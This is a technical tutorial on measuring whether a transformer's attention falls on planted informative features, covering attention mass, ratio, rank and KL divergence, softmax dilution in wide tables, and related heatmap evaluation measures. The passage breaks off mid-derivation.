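# Measuring whether a model attends to informative features: attention mass, attention rank and KL divergence

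## Attention weights and the idea of testing a model's focus

Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models and many models for images and tables. They use attention to combine information from different parts of their input. For each part, the network assigns a weight to every part, then mixes the information from them in those proportions. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they look like percentages, and people readily take them for a record of what the model focuses on.

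One way to check a model's focus is to decide in advance which inputs matter for a task and then measure how much attention the model gives them. Researchers usually report the result as a share of the total attention, a rank among all inputs, or a KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. All three are computed from attention weights, so it helps to work out a few weights by hand.

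### One attention head, worked by hand

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text, or columns or single cells in a table. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce the token's query, key and value vectors.

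To update one token (the source token), the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Without this division, long keys would tend to produce very large scores, which make training harder. A softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. In symbols, source token *s* gives token *j* the weight *a* and receives the output *o*:

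$$a_{sj} = \frac{\exp(q_s \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_s \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_s = \sum_j a_{sj}\, v_j$$

Suppose a model predicts whether borrowers repay their loans. Each row of its table has two features, income and a random number, and the model adds a label token that stands for the answer. The label token is the source, and its query is (2, 0, 1, 1). Keys have four entries, so the head divides each dot product of query and key by √4 = 2.

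| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| Random column | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.979) |
| Label | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (2, 2) | (0.180, 0.180) |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each one by this sum gives the weights. Adding up the last column gives the output, (0.845, 1.159), which is just a weighted sum of the value vectors.

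Income gets almost three times the weight of the random column, but the random column contributes more to the output (a vector of length 0.979, against 0.665) because its value vector is four times as long. If that value vector were shortened to (0, 0.1), the random column would contribute almost nothing, but all three weights would stay the same. The weights depend only on queries and keys, so any measure computed from the weights alone would give the same result in both cases.

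This happens in trained models too. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors they collect from it are short. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, where the two largely cancelled, and −0.06 for ordinary words. The weights therefore overstate the contribution of separators much more than that of ordinary words.

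### From millions of weights to one distribution

A real model has many heads. The original transformer ran eight in parallel in each layer and joined their outputs. The half of the network that processes the input had six such layers. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head would average different kinds of information that separate heads can keep apart. They also listed as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

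The number of attention weights grows quickly. TabPFN v2 is a transformer for tables that reads labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones without training on that table. It has 12 layers with 6 heads each, according to *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026). For a table with eight features, one token per feature, plus a label token, each head produces 9 × 9 = 81 weights per row. Across 72 heads and 1,500 rows, the total is about 8.7 million weights, which the analyst wants to reduce to eight numbers, one per feature.

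The usual solution is to average. With *a* now also indexed by layer *l*, head *h* and row *r*, the average weight that feature *j* receives is

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{LHRS}\sum_{l,h,r,s} a^{(l,h,r)}_{sj}$$

where *L*, *H*, *R* and *S* count the layers, heads, rows and source tokens that the analyst chose to include. If the label token is among the receivers, the analyst can drop it and rescale the rest to add up to 1. In the hand-worked head, that leaves 0.731 for income and 0.269 for the random column. The result is the attention distribution over features.

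Studies differ in which tokens they take as the source of attention and in whether they average over layers. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) takes only the label token as source and averages over all rows, heads and layers. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) plots layers separately and shows the weight that each feature receives from every feature token and the label. Kolberg and colleagues also had to turn off TabPFN's grouping of several features into one token, because otherwise no weight would belong to a single feature.

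Averaging loses information. If one head splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two features and another splits it 0.1 to 0.9, the average is an even split, which describes neither head. Kolberg and colleagues acknowledge that attention maps vary substantially, but assume that a feature which stands out across many heads, layers and rows is probably important. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, describes averaging over heads as common practice and merging heads and layers as a major problem for interpretation. This is a concern for TabPFN v2 because *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* reports that information about which features cause which is spread across its heads.

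Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, pointed out that once a network has read the whole sentence, an attention weight applies to a word in its context and no longer to the word alone. They studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word, but the same holds for the later layers of a transformer. By layer 12, eleven layers have mixed information from other columns into the vector at the position where income entered, so attention to that position is no longer attention to income alone.

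### The test in its simplest form

An experimenter generates a table with eight columns. Two are informative features, which determine the label, and the other six are noise features, which hold random numbers unrelated to the label or the informative features. The experimenter runs the model, extracts the attention distribution and checks which columns get high attention. If the model spread its attention evenly, each column would get an eighth and the informative pair would get 25%. Hu and Ghelichi start from this design.

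Planting removes the need to guess which inputs carry information. With natural text or images, people have to mark the relevant words or regions. For real tables, a partial solution is to copy existing columns and shuffle the copies' rows, as *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does on 42 datasets. Each copy keeps realistic values but loses its link to the target.

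Testing a model's focus is useful, even though accuracy is much easier to measure, because a model can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals but only 0.815 on images from a third. Another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

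Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of that drop, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. Training with a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates raised the score on images from those sites but not on images from the outside hospital. This is shortcut learning, which *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training.

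Newer models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six visual benchmarks without the images, and on average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) found that a model with no access to images scored 55.3% on yes-or-no questions about X-rays, while two models that received the images scored 47.9% and 46.6%.

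The planted test addresses only part of this problem. It checks whether a model ignores random columns, which it gains nothing by using because they don't predict the label. A shortcut such as the hospital does predict the label in the training data, so a model that ignores six random columns might still use it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People use the test to support three claims, and they often slide from one to the next.

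| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Concentration: attention is concentrated on few features | The attention distribution, compared with equal weights |
| Location: it is concentrated on the informative features | The attention distribution and a list of informative features, fixed beforehand |
| Dependence: the prediction depends on those features | An intervention: change the features and measure the effect on the output |

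A model that puts 95% of its attention on one random column has concentrated its attention in the wrong place. Rankings can also mislead, by hiding how evenly attention is spread. If the two informative features get 15% each and the six noise features about 11.7% each, the informative features rank highest even though attention is nearly even.

Attention weights are an even less direct measure of whether a prediction depends on a feature. If income's value vector is set to zero in the hand-worked head, income keeps the highest weight but adds nothing to the output. A prediction can also depend on income when the last layer gives the income position little weight, because an earlier layer may have copied income's content into another token. In BERT, separator tokens receive large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that changing those weights does not affect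 the model's predictions of hidden words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that looking at attention weights without intervening cannot establish causality.

A model's performance doesn't measure how much its predictions depend on a feature either. Zhao and colleagues added seven noise features for every original one and compared TabPFN v2 with TabDPT, another model for tables. On the real datasets, the median loss in R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) was 0.0713 for TabDPT and 0.0014 for TabPFN v2. They did not take this as proof that TabDPT's predictions responded to the noise, so they shuffled one noise feature among the rows to be predicted, held everything else fixed and measured how much the predictions changed. TabDPT's predictions changed more than 8.5 times as much as TabPFN v2's.

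Interventions need a comparison too. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped a patient's X-ray for one with the opposite diagnosis, the model Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers. It changed almost as many, 13.6%, when the new X-ray had the *same* diagnosis, so the change in diagnosis had little effect beyond that of swapping the image.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasons that the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

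They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should never use human judgements or human-made answer keys. A model that gets a case wrong may have used the wrong inputs, and a faithful explanation has to show those inputs, however odd they look. Under this rule, attention on words that annotators marked is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The two are easy to confuse. Tutek and Šnajder, for example, define a faithful measure as one that reflects the true reasons for a decision, but then describe it in concrete terms as attention that falls mostly on words a human reader would call relevant.

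A planted feature is a better standard than an annotator's opinion because the experimenter knows that it determines the label. This establishes what a good model *should* use, but not whether this model uses it. Even in a perfectly controlled experiment, a claim about where attention falls is therefore closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, which requires evidence that the model's predictions depend on the feature. A long-running dispute over whether attention can count as explanation is largely about the difference between the two.

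*ICE* (2026) used e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which people marked the words that justify the answer. For three language models, it measured the correlation between how well attention matched the marked words and how faithful the attention was. The correlations were 0.016, 0.033 and 0.016, so agreement with the annotators gave almost no information about whether attention was faithful.

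Those faithfulness scores are also open to some doubt, because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Researchers use indirect tests, typically removing the supposedly important words and checking how the output changes. The choice of test can change the conclusion. In *ICE*, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% on e-SNLI when the test deleted words and 42.6% when it replaced them with other text, where about 50% is no better than chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists the validation of faithfulness tests as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that a long enough search would find a counterexample to almost any method. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs.

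## Attention mass, ratio and rank: what the arithmetic allows

An attention distribution over hundreds of columns is too long to read, so researchers reduce it to a few numbers. Hu and Ghelichi use four, in addition to KL divergences. Suppose *k* of the *n* features are informative.

Attention mass, written *M*, is the total share of attention on the informative features. The attention ratio is the mean attention per informative feature divided by the mean attention per other feature:

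$$M = \sum_{j\ \text{informative}} \bar a_j, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{M/k}{(1-M)/(n-k)}$$

The other two measures use each feature's rank by attention, where the most attended feature has rank 0. The mean attention rank is the average rank of the informative features. The top-k share is the fraction of the informative features that are among the *k* most attended.

| Measure | Best value | Chance value | Chance, k = 2, n = 8 | Chance, k = 2, n = 512 |
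|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 1 | k/n | 0.25 | 0.0039 |
| Attention ratio | no upper limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean attention rank | (k − 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | 3.5 | 255.5 |
| Top-k share | 1 | k/n | 0.25 | 0.0039 |

"Chance" means equal weights on all features for mass and ratio, and the average over random orderings of the features for the two rank measures. With two informative features, the best mean rank is 0.5, because they then occupy positions 0 and 1.

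A random order puts all *k* informative features on top with probability 1/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. That is 1 in 28 for two features out of eight, and 1 in 130,816 for two out of 512. A perfect top-2 share is therefore weak evidence in a table with few features, especially if the analyst has looked in many places. If each of TabPFN v2's 72 heads ordered eight features at random, two or three heads would probably put both informative features on top.

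A mean rank also can't be compared across tables of different widths. A mean rank of 3 is barely better than chance among 8 features and excellent among 512. A simple fix is to convert it to an AUC, here the chance that a random informative feature outranks a random noise feature:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean rank} - (k-1)/2}{n-k}$$

With *k* = 2, a mean rank of 3 gives an AUC of 0.58 for eight features and 0.995 for 512. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing explanations of time-series models, includes an AUC measure of this kind.

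### The same lead in a narrow and a wide table

Suppose that all noise features have the same score before the softmax, and that both informative features score higher by an amount *g*, the logit gap. (A logit is a score before the softmax.) Each informative feature then gets exp(*g*) times the weight of each noise feature, so the mass is

$$M = \frac{k\,e^{g}}{k\,e^{g} + n - k}$$

Now take a gap of 3.30, for which exp(*g*) is about 27, and add noise columns without changing the gap.

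| Features (n) | Attention mass | Attention ratio | Mean rank | Top-2 share | Gap needed for a mass of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 27 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.30 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 27 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.14 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 27 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.63 |
| 512 | 0.096 | 27 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.74 |

The attention mass on the informative pair falls from 0.90 to 0.096, even though each informative column still gets 27 times as much attention as each noise column. Noise columns together get over 90% of the head's attention despite that ratio. The low mass doesn't mean that the model fails to distinguish the informative pair from noise, since the pair still gets about 25 times its chance share.

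For a fixed *n* and *k*, mass and ratio can each be calculated from the other, so reporting both for a single table adds no information. They provide different information only when comparing tables of different widths, where the ratio reflects the gap and the mass reflects the informative features' share of the weighted sum.

A collapse in attention mass may or may not hurt the predictions because, as in the hand-worked head, the output also depends on the value vectors. At *n* = 512, each informative column has a weight of 0.048 and each noise column 0.0018. If all value vectors have length 1 and the two informative ones are at right angles, the informative columns add up to a vector of length 0.07. The noise columns add up to a vector of length 0.90 if their value vectors all point the same way, but only about 0.04 if they point in independent random directions, because they then mostly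 cancel.

The table's perfect ranks don't show how large the lead is. If the gap shrinks from 3.30 to 0.01, the mass in the eight-column table drops to 0.252, just above the chance value of 0.25, and the ratio drops to 1.01, but the mean rank is still 0.5 and the top-2 share is still 1. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) makes the same point about softmax in general. Moving down one rank can mean a negligible drop in score or a large one, whereas a given increase in the gap always cuts a competitor's weight by the same factor.

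Mass has a different limitation. It adds up the attention on all informative features, so it can't show that one of them gets very little. Suppose one informative feature gets 0.85 of the attention, the other gets 0.04, one noise feature gets 0.06 and the remaining five get 0.01 each. The mass is 0.89 and the ratio is 24, close to the values in the first row of the table. But the noise feature with 0.06 ranks above the second informative feature, so the top-2 share is only 0.5.

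### Why softmax weights shrink as inputs are added

The last column of the table comes from solving the formula for the gap:

$$g = \ln\frac{M\,(n-k)}{(1-M)\,k}$$

Each doubling of the number of noise features adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the gap needed for a given mass. Going from 6 noise features to 510 adds 4.44. With 512 features in total, a mass of 0.90 requires a gap of 7.74, or a ratio of about 2,300.

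*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this rule for attention to one relevant token in a language model. To guarantee the token a fixed share of attention, its score must exceed every competitor's by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Dilution can happen even when the competitors' scores differ. If *m* of them score within Δ of the relevant token, its weight can't exceed 1/(1 + *m*·exp(−Δ)). So if a constant fraction of the tokens stay within a fixed Δ as the text grows, the weight goes to zero.

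Can a model avoid this by learning larger gaps? Only up to a point, according to Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Suppose all scores lie within a range of width δ, however many inputs there are. The largest possible weight goes to an input at the top of the range with every other input at the bottom, and the smallest to the reverse. This gives

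$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, including the weight of the most relevant input.

Veličković and colleagues then proved that the scores in a trained transformer lie within such a range if its tokens come from a finite vocabulary. The network's layers are continuous functions, and attention only averages vectors, so bounded inputs give bounded queries and keys at every layer. Table cells hold real numbers, which have no finite vocabulary, but the argument still works if the numbers stay within fixed limits.

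How soon the limit matters depends on exp(δ), which can be enormous. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, had an average δ of 5.69. A head with that spread can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. In the running example, it could give the two informative features at most 54% of its attention among 512 columns. But for the Gemma 2B head with the widest spread, 14.78, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. The theorem describes what must eventually happen as tables grow, but the limit may matter only for tables far larger than any real one.

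Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and the attention weights became more equal as the sets grew. They also sharpened the softmax according to how spread out the weights were, but this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Sharpening shifts weight towards the item with the highest score, so it can't help much when that item is the wrong one.

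In real data, some noise features are harder to tell from informative ones than others, and a few hard ones can cause most of the loss in attention mass. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) derives the attention on a target passage when some distracting passages score closer to it than the rest. The same calculation works for tables. With 512 features and a gap of 7.74 between informative and noise scores, the mass is 0.90. If a tenth of the noise features move up until they trail by only 3.30, the mass drops by 0.41, to 0.49. If another tenth move up, it drops by only 0.15 more, to 0.34.

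Some language models counteract dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the input length, *n*. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) list several that use log *n* and one method, YaRN, that uses its square. They proved that, in a simplified model where all tokens are equally similar, attention becomes almost uniform if the factor is much smaller than log *n*, and each token attends only to itself if it is much larger.

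Such a factor would reverse the trend in the running example. Since 512 is 8 cubed, its logarithm is three times that of 8, so the gap would grow from 3.30 to 9.90 and the mass would rise from 0.90 to 0.99 as the table gets wider. Hayase and Karakida showed that no single growth rate suits every model, because the right one depends on how many competitors score close to the top. When they fitted a factor of (log *n*) raised to a power, powers of 2 to 2.5 worked best for the language model Qwen-7B-Chat on long texts, while a small GPT model that learned its own factor ended up with powers of 0.4 to 0.5. Anyone comparing attention mass across input sizes should first check whether the model rescales its scores.

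A more radical option is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses entmax, a family of functions that also turn scores into weights summing to 1 but give exactly zero to any score below a threshold. In the simplest version, sparsemax, the weight is the score minus the threshold, or zero if that is negative. With two equally informative features, the threshold is 0.5 below their score, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Any noise feature that scores more than 0.5 below them gets zero weight, so a gap of 3.30 gives a mass of 1 whether the table has 8 columns or 512.

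Vasylenko and colleagues proved that adding an input to a softmax always reduces the weights of existing inputs, whereas entmax can leave them unchanged. A version of entmax that adapts its scaling to input length was trained on 64-token inputs and reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens. When many inputs are relevant, however, a sparse head may ignore too many of them. Sparse weights also complicate ranking, because many features tie at zero and an informative feature among them has no meaningful rank.

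The formulas above describe one softmax and don't carry over to an average of several heads. Suppose that at *n* = 512 one head has a gap of 7.74 and another attends equally to everything. Averaging their attention weights gives a mass of 0.45 and a ratio of 210, which corresponds to a gap of 5.35. Neither head has that gap, and the average of their two gaps is 3.87.

### When noise scores vary at random

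In the running example all noise features have the same score, so adding more of them can't worsen an informative feature's rank. Real noise scores vary, and the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The highest of 6 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 510 draws is on average 3.04 above. These averages use an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

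To see what this does to ranks, let the noise scores be independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let both informative features score exactly *g*. The ranks are perfect only if every noise feature scores below *g*:

$$P(\text{perfect rank}) = \Phi(g/\sigma)^{\,n-k}$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draw falls less than *x* standard deviations above the mean. With *g* = 3.30 and σ = 1, the probability is 99.7% for eight features and 78% for 512. Raising σ to 1.5 lowers these figures to 92% and less than 0.1%, so a modest increase in the variation of the noise matters far more when there are many features.

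In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to bound a language model's accuracy. They assumed that the model can do no better than a base rate when the decisive evidence gets too little attention. Under that assumption, for the model to stay accurate as the number *N* of distractors grows, the evidence's score has to rise at least as fast as σ√(2 ln *N*).

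σ√(2 ln *N*) grows more slowly than the gap needed to keep the mass constant, which grows logarithmically. For σ = 1, it rises from 1.9 to 3.5 between 6 and 510 distractors, while the gap needed for a mass of 0.90 rises from 3.30 to 7.74. A wide table therefore tends to reduce mass long before it worsens the ranks, unless the noise scores vary a lot.

Random variation in the noise features' scores also lowers the mass and the ratio. Exponentiating raises the weight of high-scoring features more than it lowers the weight of low-scoring ones, so with σ = 1 the average noise feature gets about 1.65 times the weight of one that scores exactly 0. With 512 features, this reduces the mass from 0.096 to about 0.06 and the ratio from 27 to about 16. The ratio therefore reflects the gap exactly only when all noise features have the same score.

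*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which added items compete for attention. They add weight to the denominator of the softmax, and they create more opportunities for an extreme score. In the groups of correlated items that Park studied, subtracting the logarithm of the group's size from each item's score corrects for the number of items but not for extreme scores. Averaging the scores within a group before exponentiating also dampens the extreme scores. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) observed both lower ranks and lower mass for relevant facts after adding background text to language models' inputs.

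Averaging attention weights over rows and heads before ranking reduces the effect of noise features that score high by chance, provided that different ones do so each time. A noise feature that scores high in every row will still rank high. Hu and Ghelichi ranked averaged weights and found a perfect top-2 share in tables of up to 512 features, which suggests that the informative features' lead was large compared with any consistent differences among the noise features.

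### The same measures for heatmaps

Researchers who test explanations of image models use almost the same measures. The explanations are heatmaps, which give each pixel a relevance score for the model's answer. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a heatmap test that uses computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. In the simple version, each question is about one object, for example what material a small blue-green sphere is made of, and that object's pixels form the mask where the relevance should lie.

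Relevance mass accuracy is the relevance inside the mask divided by the relevance in the whole image. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the *K* most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask. These are attention mass and top-k share with pixels in place of features. The average mask covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so the chance level is about 0.026 for both.

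Arras and colleagues computed heatmaps for a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and scored the heatmaps for its correct answers. They also scored these heatmaps against a larger mask that covers every object in the picture. The table gives the average scores for four of the methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction score backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the actual one. SmoothGrad averages sensitivities over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map from one of the later layers.

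| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Chance (approximate) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two measures put the methods in largely the same order, but they can differ a lot for a single method. SmoothGrad scores 0.73 on mass and 0.34 on rank for all objects. This happens when a few very relevant pixels on the objects make up most of the total, while many of the next most relevant pixels are in the background. Grad-CAM scores higher on rank than on mass, because its relevance is spread so widely that the many low values outside the mask outweigh the high ones inside. Its average rank accuracy of 0.17 on target objects is misleading, because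 the median is 0.01. It missed the object almost completely on at least half of the questions and did much better on some others.

As Arras and colleagues explain, a few extreme pixels outside the mask can greatly reduce the mass but barely affect the rank. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls mass accuracy and a top-pixel overlap measure similar to rank complementary for this reason.

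Part of the difference in CLEVR-XAI may come from how Arras and colleagues prepared the heatmaps. They had to combine each pixel's three colour channels into one value, and they chose the method that scored best on each measure. They squared the values for mass and took the largest for rank. Squaring gives high values a larger share of the total. Squaring the attention weights in the 512-column example and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise the mass from 0.096 to 0.74 without changing any ranks.

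*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) points out that a larger mask catches more relevant pixels by chance. Similarly, two features out of eight would have an attention mass of 0.25 if attention were spread evenly. In CLEVR-XAI, the mass accuracy of the plain gradient method rose from 0.49 to 0.82 when Arras and colleagues kept only target objects of more than 1,000 pixels. Chance explains only a little of that rise, since even the largest object covers only an eighth of the image. Arras and colleagues suggest that large objects may be easier for the model.

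The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes both measures as widely used for checking heatmaps against marked regions such as tumours. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses rank accuracy to compare models of different sizes.

All of these scores assume that the model bases its answer on the marked region, as *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) states. This assumption can fail, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg saw in human-made answer keys. In one of Arras and colleagues' examples, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered brown. Every heatmap scored 0.0 on mass. The network had apparently looked at a small brown cylinder nearby, so heatmaps that pointed to the cylinder were probably right about the network and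 wrong only when judged against the mask.

Arras and colleagues could limit this problem by keeping only correct answers and by checking questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. They assumed that the network used the right part of the image and used the scores to judge the heatmaps. The planted-feature test instead treats attention weights as a record of what the model uses and evaluates the model on that basis. A low attention mass can therefore mean that the model neglects the informative features, or that it uses them in a way its attention weights don't show.

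## KL divergence from a reference distribution: direction, floor weight and scale

Mass, ratio and rank only compare informative features with the rest. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the whole attention distribution, weight by weight, with a reference distribution that the analyst chooses. For two distributions *p* and *q* over the same *n* features,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

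The logarithm is positive where *p* gives a feature more weight than *q* and negative where it gives less. The sum is the average of these logarithms, weighted by *p*. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If *q* gives zero weight to a feature that has some weight in *p*, the divergence is infinite. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, where one nat is 1.44 bits.

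KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With *p* = (0.99, 0.01) and *q* = (0.5, 0.5), D(*p*‖*q*) is 0.64 but D(*q*‖*p*) is 1.61. D(*q*‖*p*) is larger because the distributions differ most on the second feature, by a factor of 50, and *q* puts half its weight there while *p* puts only 1%.

Hu and Ghelichi use the attention distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence and compare it with two references. KL from uniform gives every feature a reference weight of 1/*n*, so a high value means concentrated attention. KL from target uses a distribution with equal weights on the informative features and a floor weight of 10⁻⁶ on each noise feature, so a low value means attention close to the ideal. The target needs the floor weight because softmax gives every feature some attention, and exact zeros would make the divergence infinite.

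### KL from uniform measures concentration on anything

With *u* for the uniform distribution and *a* for the attention distribution (dropping the bar), the definition simplifies to

$$D(a\,\|\,u) = \sum_j a_j \ln(n\,a_j) = \ln n - H(a), \qquad H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

*H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly the attention is spread. It ranges from 0, when one feature gets all of the attention, to ln *n*, when all *n* features get the same amount. KL from uniform is therefore at most ln *n*, which is 2.08 for eight features and 6.24 for 512.

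This formula doesn't depend on which features are informative. In the eight-column example, each informative feature gets 0.45 of the attention and KL from uniform is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if two noise features got those weights instead.

A higher value isn't always better. With eight columns, splitting all attention equally between the two informative features gives ln(*n*/*k*), or 1.39, while putting it all on one of them gives 2.08, even though the model then ignores the other.

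If weights are equal within each group, KL from uniform depends only on the mass *M* and the numbers of features:

$$D(a\,\|\,u) = M\ln\frac{Mn}{k} + (1-M)\ln\frac{(1-M)\,n}{n-k}$$

The table continues the running example, with a logit gap of 3.30 at every width.

| Features (n) | Attention mass | KL from uniform | Ceiling, ln n | Share of ceiling | KL from target, floor 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
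| 8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.08 | 46% | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.17 | 2.77 | 42% | 1.79 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 4.16 | 23% | 4.49 |
| 512 | 0.096 | 0.22 | 6.24 | 3.5% | 6.54 |

KL from uniform rises and then falls as the table widens. A given mass on two features is further from an even spread in a wider table, but the mass also shrinks, and eventually this lowers KL more than the extra width raises it. KL is almost the same for 8 and 64 features, even though the mass has halved.

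This makes a fixed threshold hard to interpret. Hu and Ghelichi point out that KL from uniform stayed above 0.2 in tables of 4 to 512 features and conclude that attention stayed sharp. If weights are equal within the informative group and within the noise group, a KL of 0.2 means a mass of about 0.81 on the informative features when there are four features in total, but only about 0.09 when there are 512. A mass of 0.09 is far above the chance value of 0.004, so attention isn't uniform, but 91% of it is on noise.

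A KL divergence of 0.2 can also arise when the model doesn't focus on informative features. If the scores in a wide table are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence from uniform is about σ²/2. A standard deviation of 0.63 is therefore enough to produce 0.2, provided that averaging over rows and heads doesn't cancel out the variation.

Averaging heads can also hide concentration within each head, because the KL divergence of an average distribution can't exceed the average of the separate divergences. The two heads from the earlier example, with opposite splits of 0.9 to 0.1, each have a KL divergence from uniform of 0.37, but their average is uniform, so its divergence is 0.

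### Three parts of KL from target

KL from target depends on which features are informative, but it combines several kinds of deviation from the target. To separate them, let *w* be the floor weight and *T* = 1 − (*n* − *k*)*w* the target's total weight on the informative features. Let *b* and *c* be the distributions of attention within the informative and noise groups, so that *a*_j = *M b*_j for each informative feature *j*.

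An informative feature has a target weight of *T*/*k*, so its term in the sum is

$$M b_j \ln\frac{M b_j}{T/k} = M b_j\left[\ln\frac{M}{T} + \ln(k\,b_j)\right]$$

The shares *b*_j add up to 1, so the whole informative group contributes *M* ln(*M*/*T*) plus *M*(ln *k* − *H*(*b*)). The same steps for the noise group give

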